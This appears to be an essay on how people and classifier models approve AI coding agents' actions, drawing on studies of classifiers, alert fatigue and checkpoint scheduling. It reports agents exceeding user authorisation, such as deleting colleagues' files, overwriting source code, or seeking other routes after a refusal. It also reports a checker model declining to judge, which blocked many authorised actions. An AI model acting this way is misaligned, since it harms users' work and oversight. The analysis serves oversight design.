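In Claude Code's automatic mode, some actions go ahead without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. Most others, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's prose, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick pass that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the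 software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of the classifier.

| Test | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The sample has only 52 overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, so the true miss rate for them could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

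In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Software has difficulty determining whether a user has given permission, but the user can often answer immediately, because the question is about what they meant.

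In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, then compared the decisions of each agent's automatic checker with an answer key.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
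| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. These results are far worse than Anthropic's, largely because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

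When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent could touch, the checkers allowed only 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. In a separate comparison across several models, adding facts about each target, such as its owner, cut the miss rate from 9% to 1% when the rule was present but barely changed it when the rule was missing (58% without the facts, 59% with them). A colleague's name on a file is counterevidence only if the user wanted colleagues' files left alone, so an approval screen needs to show the restriction as well as the fact.

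When the scope was stated from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. This is a best case, because the sentences stating the scope came from the answer key and real users will forget some restrictions. Even so, one question about scope before the work begins could replace many later approval requests.

Replacing Claude Code's usual checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced misses from 10 of 24 to one. This happened only because the stronger model declined to answer the requests that needed a reasoned decision, and Claude Code blocks an action when the checker gives no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

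Screening should leave people more time for the remaining requests. In the travel experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people spent an average of about 12 seconds on each prompt when a model handled some of the actions, up from about 8, so total time fell only from 142 seconds to 120. The extra time didn't lead people to refuse more of the out-of-scope actions.

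### Signals that people see too often

Habituation is a long-standing problem in computer security. In a field experiment published in 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied the consent dialogs shown to more than 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People agreed more readily when a dialog resembled a software licence, apparently because years of seeing licences had made clicking "accept" a habit.

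People don't ignore every warning, however. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed about 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked through 70% of the warnings about faulty encryption certificates in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox, so the design of a warning, or how often it is false, may matter a great deal.

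One remedy is to keep changing how a warning looks. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found with brain scans that people's visual response to a security warning drops after a few exposures, but drops less when the warning's appearance varies. In the group's three-week field experiment, published in 2018, people installing phone apps heeded warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance changed.

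Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog many times and then changed the important text in it. People noticed the change more often when they had to swipe over that text or type it out before continuing.

Both remedies bring attention back to the screen, which helps only if the screen shows something useful. Someone who retypes `python3 setup.py` has read it but still doesn't know what the script does. For the storage folder, it would make more sense to have the approver retype "read three days ago", and only on requests that have such a line. If every deletion required retyping, people would probably get used to that too.

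When most alerts are of little use, people override many of them, as doctors do with medical software. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Like the 93% figure, these rates don't prove carelessness. A 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 53% of alerts for outpatients, and that about half of the overrides the researchers reviewed were appropriate.

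Repetition seems to reduce people's responses to alerts more than time alone does. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and less likely to accept reminders when more were repeats. But the researchers found no steady decline over time in responses to newly introduced alerts. Cutting repeated and uninformative approval requests may therefore help more than redesigning them.

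In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond to warnings about AI in everyday use. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a separate model checked each reply for problems such as invented facts or overconfidence. For one week the extension recorded the problems silently, and for another it put a coloured label under the reply.

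In their next message, users carried on with the task or changed the subject without questioning the reply after 64.7% of visible warnings and 72.1% of hidden ones. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of visible warnings and 8.7% of hidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms.

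The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and more than 90% of those flags were for low-severity problems. A label that appears so often gives people little reason to single out any one reply. Some participants also took the absence of a warning as reassurance, and one said the extension made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Elangovan and colleagues' logs would not include any checking that people did outside the chat. But participants could earn a bonus for rating the warnings, so they probably paid more attention to them than ordinary users would.

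### When almost every request is harmless

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss a hazard, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of checking luggage on an X-ray screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

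Later experiments have mostly confirmed it, including with professionals. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues had radiologists read the same set of mammograms twice, once mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and once in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the other session. In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found that people sorting email, a task closer to an approver's, also missed a larger share of malicious messages when those messages were rare.

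The causes of these misses are less settled. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people caught most of the rare targets if they could take back their last answer, which suggests that many misses happen because people press "no" out of habit. But another group found that people still missed many targets with this option when the luggage pictures were more realistic. An approval screen could still hold an approved deletion for ten seconds and show an "undo" button, with little downside.

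Much of the prevalence effect is a change in response bias. People who rarely find anything become less inclined to report a target, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Whether that is a mistake depends on the loss from each kind of error, as recalculating the ledger experiment for a base rate of 1% shows. The next table covers 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and assumes that people refuse at the rates Hossain and colleagues observed. As before, approving a harmful request counts as a loss of 20 and refusing a good one as a loss of 1.

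| Screen | Harmful requests refused | Good requests refused | Refusals that stop harm | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 4.5 | 83 | 5.2% | 0.193 |
| Exact inputs | 5.7 | 99 | 5.4% | 0.186 |
| Log | 6.8 | 124 | 5.2% | 0.189 |
| Ledger | 7.6 | 140 | 5.1% | 0.189 |

On every screen, only about 5% of refusals would stop a harmful action. The ledger stops three more harmful actions than the plain description, but it also blocks 58 more good ones. Approving everything unread would give an average loss of 0.200, hardly worse than the loss with any of the screens. Once the extra reading time is included, the ledger would be worth using instead of the plain description only if a harmful approval wasted almost two hours of work.

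People would refuse less often if 19 in 20 of their refusals turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose people using the ledger came to refuse only 2% of good requests, with their d′ unchanged. They would stop 39% of harmful requests instead of 76%, but the average loss would fall to 0.14. Given the losses assumed for each kind of error, becoming less suspicious is the right response when harmful requests are rare.

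This response is wrong when the harm is severe. If approving a harmful request were 1,000 times as bad as refusing a good one, the same change would raise the average loss from 2.6 to 6.1. A request for a permanent deletion that arrives among a hundred requests for test runs will get only as much attention as a test run needs.

Airport security deals with this by inserting pictures of fake threats, so that screeners find something now and then. Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, also reduced misses for a while afterwards. Software could insert a fake harmful request among an approver's real ones and explain the mistake if they approved it. A firm could then see how many harmful requests its staff allow, which it can't learn from the approval rate. The fakes would also take up staff time and might make staff refuse more good requests. The agent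 must never be able to carry out a fake request.

### Deciding in a hurry

In 2024, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Relying on the AI saves time, which can be sensible when the AI is probably right. Time pressure made some forms of assistance more beneficial relative to others. How people used the assistance also depended on whether they generally tended to overrely on the AI. A screen that works well in an unhurried trial may therefore do worse in a busy office, and a single design may not suit everyone.

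Designers can also give people more time for some decisions. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people given more time were better at moving away from an AI's wrong suggestion. The researchers then gave people more time on cases where the AI was less confident. Combined with an explanation, this improved decisions when the AI was unsure and wrong. This approach doesn't help people catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

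Hurried approvals can also mislead software that learns from them. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that treats 50 quick approvals as a lasting preference could give the agent more freedom when the user was only tired.

### How far the experiments resemble real approvals

The experiments on reasoning differ from everyday approval in almost every respect that matters here.

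| Setting | Time per decision | Decisions per person | Share that were bad | Who supplied the reasons | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers, Koriat and colleagues | About 3 minutes | 10 | About a third | The participant | None described |
| Premortems at Savannah River, EFCOG | About 3 hours | One plan | Unknown | The project team | Later project reviews |
| Reviews of AI plans, Ghosh and colleagues | Up to 12 minutes | 5 | 60% | A model's list or the participant | None described |
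| Ledger, Hossain and colleagues | 33 seconds | 12 | 50% | Software | None described |
| Travel assistant, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 8 seconds | 18 | 39% | Nobody | None described |
| Claude Code in everyday use | Probably seconds | Dozens or hundreds a day | Unknown, probably small | Usually nobody | Late or none |

Writing out reasons takes too long for routine approvals. Evidence that software has already found is easier to use in these cases, because people can read one line in seconds. But nobody has tested whether they still read the line after a thousand requests.

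Lack of feedback may matter as much as lack of time. An approver who approves without reading gets the right result 98 or 99 times in a hundred and may never hear about the mistakes. If a deletion causes invoices to fail a month later, the person who approved it may not connect the two, and so learns that approving quickly is safe.

### Choosing when to ask

If attention is scarce, software has to choose when to ask for it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the start until they found the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

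Their model estimates the total time for every possible set of checkpoints. A checkpoint always takes some time to confirm. If the agent has made a mistake since the last one, the user also has to find and correct it, and the agent has to repeat the work. The expected time for a stretch of work from one checkpoint to the next, leaving out the work that remains after it, is therefore roughly

confirmation time + probability of a mistake × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work).

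Frequent checkpoints add confirmation time but leave less work to search and redo after a mistake. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. Checkpoints should be more frequent when mistakes are more common or the work takes longer to repeat.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but the extra checks made the task slightly longer when it came late.

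This is good evidence for a well-placed check during tasks that often go wrong. The agents' assumed accuracy gave them only about a one-in-three chance of finishing these tasks without a mistake, and nearly every trial contained a mistake. The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake whenever they check, but in the earlier sessions the eight participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 runs.

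The larger limitation is that the model measures harm only in time. An agent can redo a badly edited image, but it can't reverse a permanent deletion or the leak of a password. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other kinds of harm, and that researchers explore compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### A policy for the storage folder

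Asking a person isn't automatically the safe choice. Suppose an approver matches the ledger users' refusal rates for both harmful and good deletions, and takes 33 seconds over each deletion. If one unit of loss equals a minute, the earlier worked example gives these averages.

| What the software does | Folder read in the past week | Folder not read |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | 2.81 | 0.09 |
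| Asks the approver | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Refuses without asking | 0.86 | 1.00 |

For a folder that nothing has read, deleting without asking results in the smallest loss, because most of the loss from asking is reading time and unnecessary refusals. For a recently read folder, asking is better than deleting but worse than refusing, and would be worthwhile only if the approver were more accurate. Someone who always answered correctly would lose only the 33 seconds of reading time, a loss of 0.55, so it could make sense to ask the accountant rather than whoever is at the keyboard.

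These figures use approval rates from different tasks, and a loss of 20 minutes is far too low for a deletion that destroys a firm's invoices. With a larger loss, deleting unread folders without asking would also stop being the option that loses the least time. The designer's best option is then to make the action reversible. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the harms with known outcomes were unrecoverable. Their filesystem, which holds changes back until the user accepts them, let agents find and undo hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the filesystem succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

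A trial run can also reveal effects that aren't visible in the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed the command, which also overwrote the project's source code. A report of the command's effects in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, showed the overwritten file and gave grounds for blocking the command. The agent then copied the files itself. These reports were typically under a kilobyte, small enough to fit on an approval screen, although the approver in that study was a model.

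A firm could combine these results into a policy with different treatment for each kind of action.

| Kind of action | What the software does | When it asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and reversible, such as editing a draft | Runs it and keeps the old version | Once, with a list of changes at the end |
| Uncertain, such as running an unknown script | Does a trial run or looks up the missing fact | Only if the answer depends on what the person knows or wants |
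| Irreversible, such as permanent deletion or sending data outside the firm | Checks the user's restrictions, the backup and the evidence against the action | Every time, with no option to approve all similar requests |

For the cloud storage bill, the software would first prompt the approver to say whether the agent may remove folders and whether any are off limits. When the agent proposes deleting the large folder, the software would check the access log, find the read from three days ago, and look up which account made it. If the billing program made the read, the agent would drop the proposal and nobody would get a request. If the virus scanner made it, the read would no longer count against deletion.

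Even in that second case, the software would move the folder to a holding area for four months instead of deleting it, and would record every attempt to open it. The accountant who copies figures from the folder every quarter would try to open it during that time, and the failed attempt would appear in the record. The firm would keep paying up to $60 a month for storage in the meantime, but it could restore the folder in minutes.

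If the software can't identify the account, the folder stays where it is and the accountant gets this question: "Something read this folder three days ago, and we can't tell what. Do you or any of your reports use it?" Only a person has this knowledge. The answer options should include "I don't know", which keeps the folder in place.

If nobody tried to open the folder for four months, the software would ask for permission to delete it permanently. The request would name the folder, quote the user's restriction, and state whether a backup exists and whether anyone has tried to open the files. Salerno and colleagues note that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a person who refuses should also say what is off limits. Otherwise, the agent might empty the folder instead of deleting it.
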